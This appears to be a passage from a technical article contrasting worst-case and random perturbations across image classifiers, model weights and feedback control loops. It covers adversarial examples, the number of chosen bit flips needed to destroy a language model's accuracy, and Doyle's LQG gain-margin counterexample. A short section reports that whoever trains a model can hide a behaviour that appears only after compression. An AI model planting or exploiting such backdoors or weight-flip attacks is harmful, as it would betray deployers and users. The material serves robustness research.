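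They tested the prediction on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. When the adversary was restricted to between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the average length needed to change the label was within 10% of the formula. In another test, the adversary could only overlay copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. These overlays made up less than half a percent of the dimensions, but one too faint for people to see still changed the label.

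If the boundary is nearly flat, testers can also estimate the distance to the nearest error from the failure rate under noise. When Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ pushes an image past a flat boundary 1% of the time, the boundary is 2.33σ away. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* calculates that for small colour images with 3,072 inputs and σ = 0.1, noise has a typical length of 5.54, but the boundary at this failure rate is only 0.23 away. The paper found that trained networks roughly follow this rule. The largest departure was in an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

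In one of the paper's examples, the method overestimated the distance to the nearest error because the noise had crossed a boundary that was farther away. Noise of length 31.4 made a network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of draws, which implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at the poodle label found one at 0.189, but an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance.

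### A 1% error rate on random bits

For some kinds of data, small changes can reach a classifier's errors from many inputs even if the boundary is not flat at all. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proved this for inputs that are strings of n random bits. For any classifier that gets 1% of strings wrong, changing at most 1.17√n bits per string is enough to raise the error rate to 50% when n is large. A slightly weaker bound of 1.52√n holds for every n.

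With 10,000 bits, the large-n formula gives 117 changes, or 1.2% of the string. Flipping 117 bits at random instead does not raise the error rate. A random string with random bits flipped is still a random string, so the classifier still gets exactly 1% wrong.

The proof depends on how many strings are within a given number of bit changes of the error set. Suppose the errors are the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the errors have fewer than about 4,884. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, and changing at most 117 ones to zeros turns each of them into an error. An older theorem shows that any other set containing 1% of the strings has at least as many strings within 117 changes of it.

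The result applies only if the classifier already makes some errors, since a perfect classifier has no error set to reach. It also requires the data to be random bits, and Diochnos and colleagues state that neither their bound nor the others known at the time covered images. The full version of *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) also notes that a damaging change may exist without anyone being able to compute it in a reasonable time.

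Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how far real images depart from such assumptions. As resolution rises, the share of the input space occupied by a class's images shrinks at least exponentially. When they put their measurements into a related theorem, which requires each class to be spread out, its lower bound on the probability of a nearby error was negative and therefore guaranteed nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, similarly treats high-dimensional bounds as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

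Even so, attacks did get easier as resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, some with defences, on the same pictures at sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For a ResNet-50 (a common image network) trained to resist attacks on pictures of vegetable seeds, the typical change per colour value needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time fell from 0.016 to 0.0066 as resolution rose.

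The total length of the perturbation rose, however, from about 1.7 to 4.6, because the larger picture has 39 times as many values. Enlarging the small picture together with its perturbation would have multiplied the length by 6.25, so the extra pixels did help the attacks, though less than the per-pixel figure suggests. Whether this gain comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is not yet known.

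### Rossolini's test of representativeness

If an attack relies on such an unusual direction, its success may be weak evidence about the risk from random noise. Rossolini tested this in January 2026 by gradually changing the perturbation from random noise to the attack. The main experiments used 2,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and four pretrained classifiers: ResNet-50, WideResNet-101, VGG-16 and ViT-B.

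Besides the random search with up to 700,000 draws per image, Rossolini measured how often perturbations similar to an attack's also fail:

1. Run an attack on the image and record the direction v of its perturbation.
2. Draw Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for each input, and add a shift of length κ along v.
3. Rescale the result to the size of the attack's perturbation and add it to the image.
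4. Repeat with 256 draws and record the share that the classifier gets wrong.

At κ = 0, the samples are ordinary random noise. As κ grows, they cluster around the attack direction v until they are nearly identical to the attack. Rossolini's reference value for κ is the fourth root of the number of input dimensions, about 19 for ImageNet.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 when each colour value could change by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. The first attack takes 20 steps along the gradient and the second takes one. The third is a new attack Rossolini designed to find broad failure regions. At each step, it averages the gradient over ten noisy perturbations around its current direction, so it favours harmful directions surrounded by other harmful ones.

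| Attack | Images it fools | Biased draws that fail (κ about 19) | κ at which 25% of draws fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step gradient attack | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| One-step gradient attack | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Broad-region attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

The attack that succeeded on every image had the least representative directions. The one-step attack, which researchers usually consider weak, succeeded on fewer images, but perturbations biased towards its directions caused errors more than four times as often. The other three classifiers showed the same pattern. For ViT-B, the rates were 1.9% for the 20-step attack and 8.2% for the broad-region attack.

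The first two columns measure different things. An attack succeeds if it finds one harmful perturbation for an image, whereas the biased rate is the share of draws that fail, averaged over images. The biased rate could therefore be well below the attack success rate even if every attack pointed toward a broad failure region.

Rossolini also compared failure rates with the classifier's confidence in its original answer. At κ = 5, the images that failed on nearly every draw were mostly those with low confidence to begin with. Around κ = 50, many confident answers failed too. Low confidence may therefore help identify images at risk from noise, though it is a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

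### Do attacks say anything about ordinary disturbances?

Rossolini concludes that attack success alone misstates the risk under noise, and recommends also reporting failure rates under biased noise. The evidence for this conclusion is strong when noise is uniform in direction. The test favours the attacks more than the reference value suggests. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, and at κ = 19 a typical draw has an alignment of about 5% with the attack. By the bound above, fewer than one uniform draw in 10⁷⁸ is so well aligned. (The alignment formula is exact only when size means total length, and is approximate for limits on each colour value.) If even the biased draws cause failures only 3.1% of the time, plain noise of the same size is unlikely to do much harm.

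A low biased rate does not show that the attack found a narrow corner, though. If the boundary is flat and the attack moves straight toward it with ten times the length needed to reach it, a draw with 5% alignment covers only half the distance. Almost every draw then leaves the label unchanged, even though everything beyond the boundary is an error. Comparing attacks on the same classifier at the same perturbation size is more informative, because the difference between 3.1% and 17.8% must come from the attacks' directions.

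The main reply to Rossolini is that real disturbances are rarely spread evenly over all directions. Fog lightens the whole picture, a dirty lens blurs neighbouring pixels together, and a miscalibrated sensor shifts all its readings the same way. In the example with vertical and horizontal lines, the costly direction is a slight darkening of the entire image. Independent noise on each pixel almost never produces that darkening, but a small drop in a camera's exposure always does. For that classifier, the attack is a better guide to ordinary risk than the noise test.

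The 2016 experiments support this reply. An adversary limited to 1% of the dimensions, picked at random, needed a perturbation only about ten times as long as an unrestricted adversary did. So noise can be random in most respects and still be dangerous if something selects among the few remaining patterns. Selecting from uniform noise is much less dangerous, because with 10,000 inputs even the worst of a million draws has less than 6% of the worst possible effect.

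The two sides disagree about which disturbances a system will meet, and testers can partly measure this. Let s be the average share of a disturbance's squared length that lies along the attack direction. For a linear cost and an attack along the gradient, a disturbance of length ε then has a typical effect of ε‖g‖√s. Uniform noise has s = 1/d, which gives the √d gap again. For ImageNet, s is about 0.0007% for uniform noise and about 0.24% for draws at κ = 19. If s were 1% for recordings of real fog or sensor drift, their typical effect would be a tenth of the worst case, or 39 times that of uniform noise of the same length.

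This calculation needs recordings that represent future conditions. A share that is small for one attack direction may be large for another. The calculation also does not apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows the gradient can make s equal to 1.

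## Noise and chosen errors in a model's own weights

The image classifier ResNet-50 has 150,528 inputs and about 25 million weights. If the loss is close to linear, the √d gap between worst-case and random perturbations is about 390-fold for the inputs and 5,000-fold for the weights.

### Why weights change after training

Cosmic radiation and low operating voltages can flip a bit in a chip's memory from 0 to 1 or back. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) list typical error rates in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*. In a data centre's error-corrected memory, one to ten bits in a trillion are wrong. In the memory on an AI chip running at normal voltage, the rate is between one in ten billion and one in 100 million, and in hardware exposed to radiation it can reach one in 100,000. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits, so it would have at most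 about one wrong bit in the data centre's memory, 1,100 in the AI chip's memory and a million in hardware exposed to radiation.

Analogue chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. This saves energy, but conductance differs from device to device and drifts over time, so nearly every weight is slightly wrong.

Rounding weights to fewer bits causes errors that usually act much like noise, though they are not random, because the same weights always round the same way.

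The natural measure of size for noise and rounding errors is the length of the vector of changes to all the weights, and for memory faults it is the number of flipped bits. By either measure, a random error falls mostly on weights that matter little, while a chosen error of the same size can fall entirely on the weights that matter most.

### Training with noisy weights

Engineers can prepare a network for weight errors by disturbing its weights during training. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories, compared two ways of doing this. Let L(w) be the network's average loss on the training examples when its weights are w. Random-noise training minimises the average loss under noise:

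L_avg(w) = E[L(w + δ)], with δ drawn from Gaussian noise of strength σ.

Here the noise strength σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, as a fraction of the largest weight in its filter, a small group of weights that work together. At a strength of 0.05, the standard deviation is 5% of that largest weight.

The other method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), minimises the worst loss in a small ball around the weights:

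L_worst(w) = max L(w + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Finding this maximum exactly is impractical, so SAM approximates the worst case by taking one step of length ε along the gradient, and trains the model to reduce the loss there.

Jacobson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to sort the CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 categories. They added random noise to the trained weights and measured accuracy on new images. The table gives each method's best result across the training strengths they tried.

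| Test noise σ | Ordinary training | Random-noise training | Worst-case training (SAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% | 61.4% | 53.6% |

At a test noise of 0.05, training with noise of the same strength gave 70.4% accuracy, while training at 0.06 gave the best result, 71.0%. With undisturbed weights, the network trained at 0.06 reached 78.0%, slightly below the 79.3% from ordinary training.

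On the training images, matching the training noise to the test noise usually worked best, but stronger training noise helped on new images because it discouraged the network from fitting the training images too closely. Jacobson and colleagues support this with a theorem that bounds the noisy loss on new images by the sum of two terms. One is the noisy loss on the training images, which grows with the training noise. The other is a penalty that shrinks as the training noise grows, so the sum can be lowest when the training noise is stronger than the test noise.

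The measured benefit of the extra noise is small, though. At a test noise of 0.05 it is 0.6 percentage points, while accuracy varied by about one point from one noise sample to the next. At 0.02 it is 0.01 points, which is no evidence of a benefit. It reaches two points only at 0.07. The evidence against training with too little noise is much stronger. A network trained at a noise of 0.02 reached only 67.1% accuracy at a test noise of 0.05.

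### Why worst-case training wins only for small noise

SAM did best at a test noise of 0.02, roughly tied at 0.03 and fell well behind from 0.05 on. Its lead under small noise seems to come mostly from higher accuracy overall. SAM raised accuracy without noise from 79.3% to 81.2%, and most of that gain remained under small noise.

SAM's lead can't be explained by the worst-case loss within a ball bounding the average loss there, because the noise lies far outside the ball SAM uses. Suppose the largest weight in each filter is 0.1. Noise of strength 0.02 then changes each weight by about 0.002, so the whole perturbation, over some 11 million weights, has a length of about 6.6. The best radius for SAM at that noise level was 0.3.

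SAM could not use a larger radius, even though larger noise would seem to call for one. At a radius of 0.8, accuracy fell to 72.3% without noise and to 19.0% at a test noise of 0.07. Jacobson and colleagues trace this to vanishing gradients. SAM updates the weights using the gradient at the disturbed point. A long step in the steepest direction leads to a region where the loss is high but nearly flat, so the gradient there is tiny and training stalls. With random noise of the strengths they used, the loss rose much more gently and the gradients stayed larger.

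Increasing the perturbation from zero during training was a partial remedy. SAM's best radius then rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and its accuracy at a test noise of 0.05 rose from 66.5% to 68.1%. But random-noise training also improved, from 71.0% to 72.4%, so stalled training explains only part of SAM's deficit. The rest may arise because SAM targets one steep direction, while the test noise is spread over millions of directions. These results don't show how well the exact worst-case objective would do, since SAM only approximates it.

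Simulations of two kinds of analogue memory gave similar results. On a resistive memory with large errors, ordinary training reached 65.6%, SAM 68.4% and random-noise training 74.0%. On a flash memory with errors about a tenth as large, ordinary training reached 79.3%, SAM 80.3% and random-noise training 79.0%. Training with random noise may therefore not help when the expected errors are small.

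### Random bit errors and the score that hides them

Unlike analogue noise, bit errors leave almost every weight exactly right and change a few, sometimes by a lot. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected more than 13 million random faults into language models, one per run, in either calculations or stored weights. Error correction repairs single flipped bits in memory, so each memory fault flipped two bits in the same weight.

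Scores fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst-affected setting. When Sun and colleagues read what the models wrote, they found that the quality of the text had dropped significantly, even though the average fall in scores makes the models look resilient.

The way testers score multiple-choice questions helps explain the difference. The model rates each option and the tester takes the one with the highest rating, so a damaged model still answers correctly if the right option keeps the highest rating. When a model writes text, each word becomes part of the input for the next, so an early error can spread. Performance fell more on tasks that needed more complex reasoning. Letting the model write out its reasoning made it more reliable on these tasks, because it could sometimes recover from a corrupted word.

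The kind of failure also changes with the error rate. Wen and colleagues flipped random bits in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and sorted the bad answers by type. At low error rates, most were grammatical but contained faulty logic, while at high rates the models produced meaningless strings. The change was abrupt on programming tasks, where all the bad answers were meaningless strings above an error rate of one flipped bit in a billion.

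The results for the lowest error rates are less informative. At one error in a trillion bits, a model with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights has an expected 0.02 flipped bits, so nearly every trial ran on an undamaged model. The faulty logic at that rate probably comes from the model's ordinary mistakes. At one error in a billion, the same model has about 24 flipped bits, and hardware faults become a more plausible cause.

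### A few chosen bits against thousands of random ones

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, measured how flipping chosen bits in a model's weights affects its accuracy. They mostly flipped sign bits, which determine whether a weight is positive or negative. Two chosen flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy on the ImageNet photographs by 99.8%. Ten flips cut accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of the 48 image classifiers they tested. In many of these classifiers, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy.

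Three language models showed the same gap on 50 mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy before | After random sign flips | After chosen sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 78% | 70% after 27 flips | 0% after 2 flips |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 80% after 100 flips | 4% after 28 flips |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 92% after 100 flips | 0% after 17 flips |

Each of the 50 problems is worth two percentage points, so these models solved one to four fewer problems after the random flips. That is too few to measure the harm precisely, but the difference between random and chosen flips is far too large to be due to chance.

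In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In the 16-bit versions, flipping one chosen bit reduced accuracy to zero on both tests, one of general knowledge and one of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In the 8-bit versions, when only the 8-bit weights could be changed, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three took three to seven flips.

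Random flips can also be harmful. A floating-point weight has exponent bits as well as a sign bit. The exponent bits set the weight's scale, so flipping one can make the weight enormously larger. Galil and colleagues found that a single random exponent flip left Qwen3-30B with an accuracy of 6%. A random test that flips only sign bits would miss this risk.

### How many bits are critical?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested random and chosen flips on some of the same models. They counted a model as failed when its perplexity on ordinary text passed 100. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to guessing the next word from 100 equally likely options. All of their undamaged models scored well below that threshold.

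Each random trial on the 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B flipped each bit with a probability of 0.0003, or about 15.7 million bits per trial. The model failed in 3.4% of 1,000 trials. The three other models tested this way failed in 0.1% or 0.2%. When the bits were chosen deliberately, all eight undefended models failed within 2 to 18 flips.

The random failures appear to have the same cause as the chosen ones. In a separate test, 26 of 500 random trials ruined the small model OPT-125M. Liu and Chen traced some of these failures to single bits, each of which could ruin the model by itself. This suggests that a random trial fails when it includes one of a few critical bits.

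If that is also true of Qwen2.5-7B, the failure rate gives a rough count of its critical bits. If there are c of them, the chance that a trial misses them all is 0.9997 to the power c. This equals 96.6% when c is about 115, out of some 52 billion bits. Guo and colleagues found between 7 and 62 bits per 16-bit model that could each, on its own, push accuracy below that of guessing. They used a different criterion and number format and may have missed some bits, but both counts suggest that critical bits are extremely rare.

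The count also shows that the chosen-flip results imply little about ordinary hardware faults. Liu and Chen's random error rate was 30 times the highest in Wen and colleagues' list. Error-corrected memory typically has one error in 100 billion bits, and at that rate the chance that any of 115 critical bits is wrong is about one in a billion. This estimate leaves out failures that require several flips together, and the exponent result suggests that it would be much too low for floating-point weights. For this 8-bit model, though, someone who can write to the memory is a far greater danger than radiation.

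A defence can do well in one test and badly in the other. Liu and Chen tried one that rewires vulnerable connections, and it had no failures in 1,000 random trials on any of four models. But chosen flips broke all eight models it protected, each within 46 flips. Another defence detects and suppresses damaged groups of weights. It gave several models better early protection against chosen flips, but it failed in every random trial because so many groups were damaged at once. Liu and Chen's own method spreads the influence of the most sensitive parts of the network over many weights. It had no failures in the random trials, and six of the eight models survived 100 chosen flips. The other two failed after 79 and 99.

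### The smallest change that alters an output

Bit-flip experiments show that small changes to a model's weights can alter its output, but they don't establish the smallest change that would do so. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) derives an exact formula for this minimum when only one layer is changed.

A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers z, by a matrix of weights W. Suppose its output has to change by v to produce a given change in the network's final scores. The weight change ΔW must then satisfy ΔW·z = v. Many matrices do, and the shortest is

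ΔW = v·zᵀ / ‖z‖², which has length ‖v‖ / ‖z‖.

No shorter one can work, because a weight change of length r moves the layer's output by at most r‖z‖.

For example, suppose the last layer of a network receives a 512-dimensional vector of length 10 and computes scores for 100 classes. The right class scores 3 and the runner-up scores 1. The smallest change in scores that makes them tie lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1, so v has length √2. The smallest weight change that produces this tie therefore has length √2/10, or about 0.141, and a slightly longer change in the same direction gives the wrong label. The layer has 51,200 weights, so a random change would need a length of about 32 for its typical effect on the gap between the two scores to reach 2. That is about 226 times the length of the smallest change.

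For several inputs at once, z becomes a matrix with one column per input. An exact solution then exists only if the desired changes are compatible. The formula also requires the later layers to be invertible near the current values, so that a change in the final scores corresponds to a single change in the layer's output. Many common networks do not meet this condition. For some of them, the method still gives a change that works, but it may not be the smallest.

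Evans and Tanner also prove a lower bound for changes to any number of layers. If the gap between the top two scores is γ, and a weight change of length r can move the scores by at most L·r, then a change that alters the label must be at least γ/(√2·L) long. In the example, γ is 2 and L is 10, which again gives 0.141. L is hard to compute for a whole network, and the bound is not guaranteed to hold if the estimate of L is too low.

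This bound is useful for judging compression, but it is strict. Rounding the weights in the example to the nearest 0.01 produces a total error of length 0.65, more than four times the guaranteed limit, yet it typically changes the gap between the scores by only 0.04, far less than the 2 needed for a tie. A company that rounds its own model can usually expect something close to this typical effect, but it may be a poor guide for a model from an untrusted source. Evans and Tanner show that whoever trains a model can hide a behaviour that appears only after the model is compressed, while keeping accuracy normal before compression. Rounding and other compression methods are predictable, so an attacker can choose weights that will produce the behaviour once compressed.

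### How hard the exact worst case is to compute

Evans and Tanner's exact formula covers one layer and a fixed set of inputs. A safety engineer would rather know whether any combination of small weight errors, on any allowed input, can produce an unsafe output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) analyses how hard this question is to answer when each weight may lie anywhere within a stated tolerance.

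If the weights are fixed and the network only adds and multiplies by them, the output is a linear function of the input, and standard methods answer the question quickly. But two layers in a row compute w₂·w₁·x, which contains a product of unknowns if both weights are uncertain. By combining such products, a network can represent any system of polynomial equations. Wurm proves that the question is then as hard as deciding whether such a system has a solution in real numbers. Complexity theorists call this class of problems ∃ℝ and generally believe that it is harder than NP, which contains most familiar hard search problems.

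Tighter tolerances don't make the problem easier in general. It is just as hard when each tolerance must be smaller than one divided by the square, or any other fixed power, of the number of weights. For a million weights, the square puts that limit at one in a trillion. Proving that a network is always safe is equally hard for networks that use ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

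The best exact verifiers for input perturbations translate the network into linear constraints with yes-or-no choices. Wurm shows that no translation of this kind can handle uncertain weights at a manageable size unless ∃ℝ = NP. But the theorem is about the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. The proof also relies on networks that use some weights in two places, as image networks routinely do. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when only one weight is uncertain.

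Bit flips differ because there are only finitely many of them, so a tester could in principle flip each bit in Qwen2.5-7B in turn. At one second per test, the 52 billion bits would take about 1,650 years, and there are more than 10²¹ pairs. A practical search can cover only a tiny fraction of those pairs, so finding no harmful pair is weak evidence that none exists.

For uncertain weights, testers can instead compute an upper bound on the loss, for example by tracking the range of possible values through each layer. These ranges tend to widen with every layer, so the bound may be far above the true worst case. The true worst case lies between this bound and the highest loss a search has found.

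## Perturbations that repeat over time in feedback control

In feedback control, a new perturbation can arrive at every step, whereas a flipped bit or a rounded weight usually doesn't change once it has occurred. Each step also starts from the state the previous one produced, so the effects compound. A modest difference between the average and the worst effect of one step can become very large over a run.

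### One number, multiplied again and again

Let x be a system's distance from its target, starting at 1. Each step multiplies x by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, independently of earlier steps.

| Quantity | Growth per step | Value after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Typical path | 0.866 | 0.056 |
| Mean of x | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of x² | 1.25 | 86.7 |
| Worst path | 1.5 | 3,325 |

The typical path shrinks because a step of 1.5 and a step of 0.5 together multiply x by 0.75, or about 0.866 (√0.75) per step. The mean stays at 1 because the two multipliers average 1, and the mean square grows because their squares, 2.25 and 0.25, average 1.25. The worst path has 20 growth steps in a row, which happens in about one run in a million.

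Control engineers usually judge a controller by the squared deviation. Its average grows without limit, even though the deviation is smaller after 20 steps than at the start in 87% of runs, and eventually shrinks toward zero in almost every run.

A simulation with a modest number of runs will probably miss this growth. A run with k growth steps ends at 3ᵏ/2²⁰. Runs with 17 or more growth steps account for 87% of the mean square, but on average they occur once in 776 runs. A sample of 100 runs has an 88% chance of containing none of them, and the estimates from such samples average about 11.5, while the true mean square is 86.7.

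Longer runs make the problem worse. After 200 steps, the mean square is about 2 × 10¹⁹, and about 98% of it comes from runs that occur less than once in 10²⁵, too rarely for any feasible simulation to find one. A tester who knows the multipliers should calculate the mean square directly, by multiplying by 1.25 at each step.

### The worst growth rate and the random one

Most systems need several numbers to describe their state, such as a position and a speed. Each multiplier then becomes a matrix, and each step replaces the state x with Ax, where A is one of N possible matrices. Engineers call this a switched system.

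If the same matrix A applies at every step, the long-run growth per step is A's spectral radius, the absolute value of its largest eigenvalue. When the matrix can change, the growth depends on the whole sequence. The joint spectral radius is the fastest growth that any sequence can sustain:

ρ_worst = lim max ‖Aₙ···A₂A₁‖^(1/n), as n → ∞.

Here A₁ is the matrix used at the first step, A₂ is the matrix used at the second, and so on. The maximum covers all sequences of length n, and ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector. If ρ_worst is below 1, every sequence drives the state to zero.

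The random counterpart replaces the maximum with an expectation:

ρ_random = lim E[‖Aₙ···A₂A₁‖^(1/n)], as n → ∞.

The expectation comes after the nth root, so ρ_random measures how fast a typical run grows. For the multipliers above, it is 0.866. A value below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the mean square stays bounded.

*On the gap between deterministic and probabilistic joint spectral radii* (Chitour, Mazanti and Sigalotti, 2020) studies switching in which a Markov chain chooses each matrix, so the probabilities for the next matrix depend only on the current one. The growth rate under random switching never exceeds the worst-case rate, because an average can't exceed the maximum. The paper's main theorem states that the two rates are equal exactly when every cycle of matrices that the random switching can produce grows at the worst-case rate.

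The multipliers fail this condition because 0.5 can repeat any number of times, halving the state at each step. Whether the typical and worst-case rates are equal depends only on which switches are possible, not on how likely they are. If 0.5 occurred once in a thousand steps, the typical rate would be 1.498, still slightly below 1.5.

Suppose two invertible matrices can follow each other in any order. Unless both preserve the same direction or other smaller subspace, equality requires that, in suitable coordinates, both are rotations or reflections multiplied by the same factor. Every sequence then grows equally fast, so the order doesn't matter.

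The random rate can also be zero when the worst rate is not. Chitour and colleagues give two 3-by-3 matrices, numbered 1 and 2, whose product is zero unless the sequence repeats the pattern 2, 1, 1, starting anywhere in it. Along that pattern the product stays the same size, so the worst rate is 1. If a fair coin picks the matrix at each step, only three of the 2ⁿ sequences of length n give a nonzero product, so the random rate is 0.

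No Markov chain of this simple kind can do better, because matrix 1 must sometimes be followed by itself and sometimes by matrix 2. But a chain in which the next matrix depends on the last two can follow the pattern exactly, and its rate is 1. For any finite set of matrices, random switching with enough memory can get arbitrarily close to the worst rate. A tester who models disturbances as independent may therefore miss growth that would come from disturbances with a longer pattern.

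### How often random switching comes near the worst rate

Maiale, Trofimova and Guglielmi (2025), in *Probabilistic Analysis of the Random Spectral Radius for a Matrix Family*, calculate how likely independent random switching is to approach the worst rate. Their simplest formulas apply to single multipliers and, more generally, to triangular matrices whose largest diagonal entry is in the same position in every matrix.

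The typical growth rate is then the geometric mean of those largest entries, weighted by their probabilities, which gives the 0.866 above. The chance of growing at the worst-case rate for n steps is pⁿ, where p is the probability of drawing a matrix with the highest entry.

The chance that random noise comes close to the worst case also falls exponentially with the number of steps. For the multipliers, the chance of growing by an average factor of at least 1.4 per step is multiplied by about 0.63 with each added step. The chance of ending above the starting point falls by only 3% per step. After 20 steps, 13% of runs are above their starting point, but after 200 steps fewer than one in 10,000 are.

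In one simulation, Maiale and colleagues used three matrices with leading entries of 3.5, 2 and 4, drawn with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The typical growth rate is 2.72 and the worst is 4. They generated 500,000 random products at each of several lengths, and the frequencies of extreme growth approached the predicted exponential rates as the products got longer. Even at the shortest length, ten steps, the worst path has a probability of about one in ten million, so 500,000 products have only a 5% chance of including it.

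These formulas don't cover matrices in general. Reordering the factors leaves the growth rate unchanged in a triangular family, but in other families it can change whether the state shrinks or grows without bound.

### Stable when held, unstable when switched

Consider the matrices

A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so the state converges to zero if either one applies at every step. For example, Aⁿ = 0.5ⁿ · [[1, 4n], [0, 1]], which goes to zero because 0.5ⁿ shrinks faster than 4n grows. Starting from a state of length 1, repeating either matrix can lengthen the state to at most 2.12, after one step.

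Now alternate them. Two steps multiply the state by

AB = [[4.25, 1], [1, 0.25]].

The larger eigenvalue of AB is (4.5 + √20)/2, or 4.486, so the state grows by a factor of √4.486, or about 2.12, per step. Neither matrix can lengthen a vector by more than this factor in one step, so no sequence grows faster. The joint spectral radius is therefore 2.12.

Each matrix is harmless on its own because it adds to only one component. A adds twice the second component to the first but does not replenish the second. B does the reverse, so each matrix replenishes the component that the other uses.

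This can also happen without an adversary. Suppose a fair coin flip determines the matrix at each step. All the entries are non-negative, so dropping terms from a product gives a lower bound on its size.

1. Split the sequence into runs of the same matrix. In a run of n steps, the off-diagonal entry moves one component into the other and multiplies it by 4n/2ⁿ.
2. The next run uses the other matrix and moves that component back, so the factors from successive runs multiply.
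3. A run lasts two steps on average. The geometric mean of 4/2ⁿ over runs is therefore 4/2², or 1, which leaves only the geometric mean of n.
4. Run lengths of 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Their geometric mean is about 1.66.
5. The state therefore typically grows by a factor of at least 1.66 per run, or √1.66 ≈ 1.29 per step.

At that rate, 20 steps multiply the state by about 160. Strict alternation multiplies it by about 3.3 million.

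A tester who checks A and B separately, each held for a whole run, would report a worst-case length of 2.12. Choosing between A and B by coin flip at each step soon produces a greater length. The joint spectral radius gives a valid limit on the growth rate because its adversary can also switch matrices at every step.

### LQG control and Doyle's counterexample

A constant parameter error can compound in a feedback loop because it acts on every signal that passes around the loop, including signals it has already distorted.

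Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control is a standard way to design such loops. It assumes that the system is linear and that Gaussian white noise, which is independent from one moment to the next, affects both the system and its sensors. The designer chooses a quadratic penalty, such as the squared deviation plus the squared control effort, and the method finds the controller that minimizes the penalty's long-run average. This controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements and a feedback rule to act on the estimate.

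When the controller can measure the whole state exactly and acts in continuous time, the optimal feedback rule keeps the loop stable even if its actuator, such as a motor, becomes half as strong or arbitrarily stronger. Engineers call this tolerable range the gain margin. In 1978 John Doyle showed that LQG guarantees no such margin once the controller has to estimate the state. MacMillan and McCuller (2026) quote his paper's entire abstract, "There are none," in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*.

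Doyle's counterexample has two state variables. Dots mark rates of change:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + m·u + w

The controller sets u and measures only x₁, with sensor noise of intensity 1. The noise w has intensity σ. The actuator's gain is m, and the controller is designed for a gain of exactly 1. The running cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q weights deviations relative to control effort.

The optimal controller has a simple form. It applies u = −f × (the sum of the two estimated states), and the filter corrects both estimates by d times the error in its prediction of the measurement, where

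f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10. The combined system of two states and two estimates is stable if every root of this polynomial has a negative real part:

s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + [16 + 200(m − 1)]s + [1 − 100(m − 1)].

The loop is stable only if all the coefficients are positive. When the gain m is 1, the last coefficient is 1 and the loop is stable. At m = 1.01 that coefficient is zero, and some deviations no longer die out. Above 1.01 it is negative, and deviations grow. At m = 1.02 they eventually double about every 16 units of time. If the gain falls instead, the loop stays stable until the drop reaches about 7%.

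With the same f but both states measured exactly, the loop would stay stable if the gain fell by 80% or rose without limit. The estimator introduces the fragility because it assumes m = 1 when it predicts the effect of each action. If the actuator is stronger than that, the estimator treats the extra movement as noise and responds wrongly.

The average cost at m = 1 doesn't show that a small gain error can destabilise the loop. It covers every noise sequence that w and the sensor can produce, but always with a gain of exactly 1. Added noise of any intensity can't destabilise a stable linear loop, because it doesn't change how existing deviations grow or shrink, whereas a gain error does. If the gain varied between machines with a standard deviation of 0.5%, about 2.3% of the machines would be unstable.

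The margin can be arbitrarily small. The loop becomes unstable if the gain rises by a fraction 1/(d·f), which is one part in a million when f = d = 1,000.

### Response to noise and worst gain

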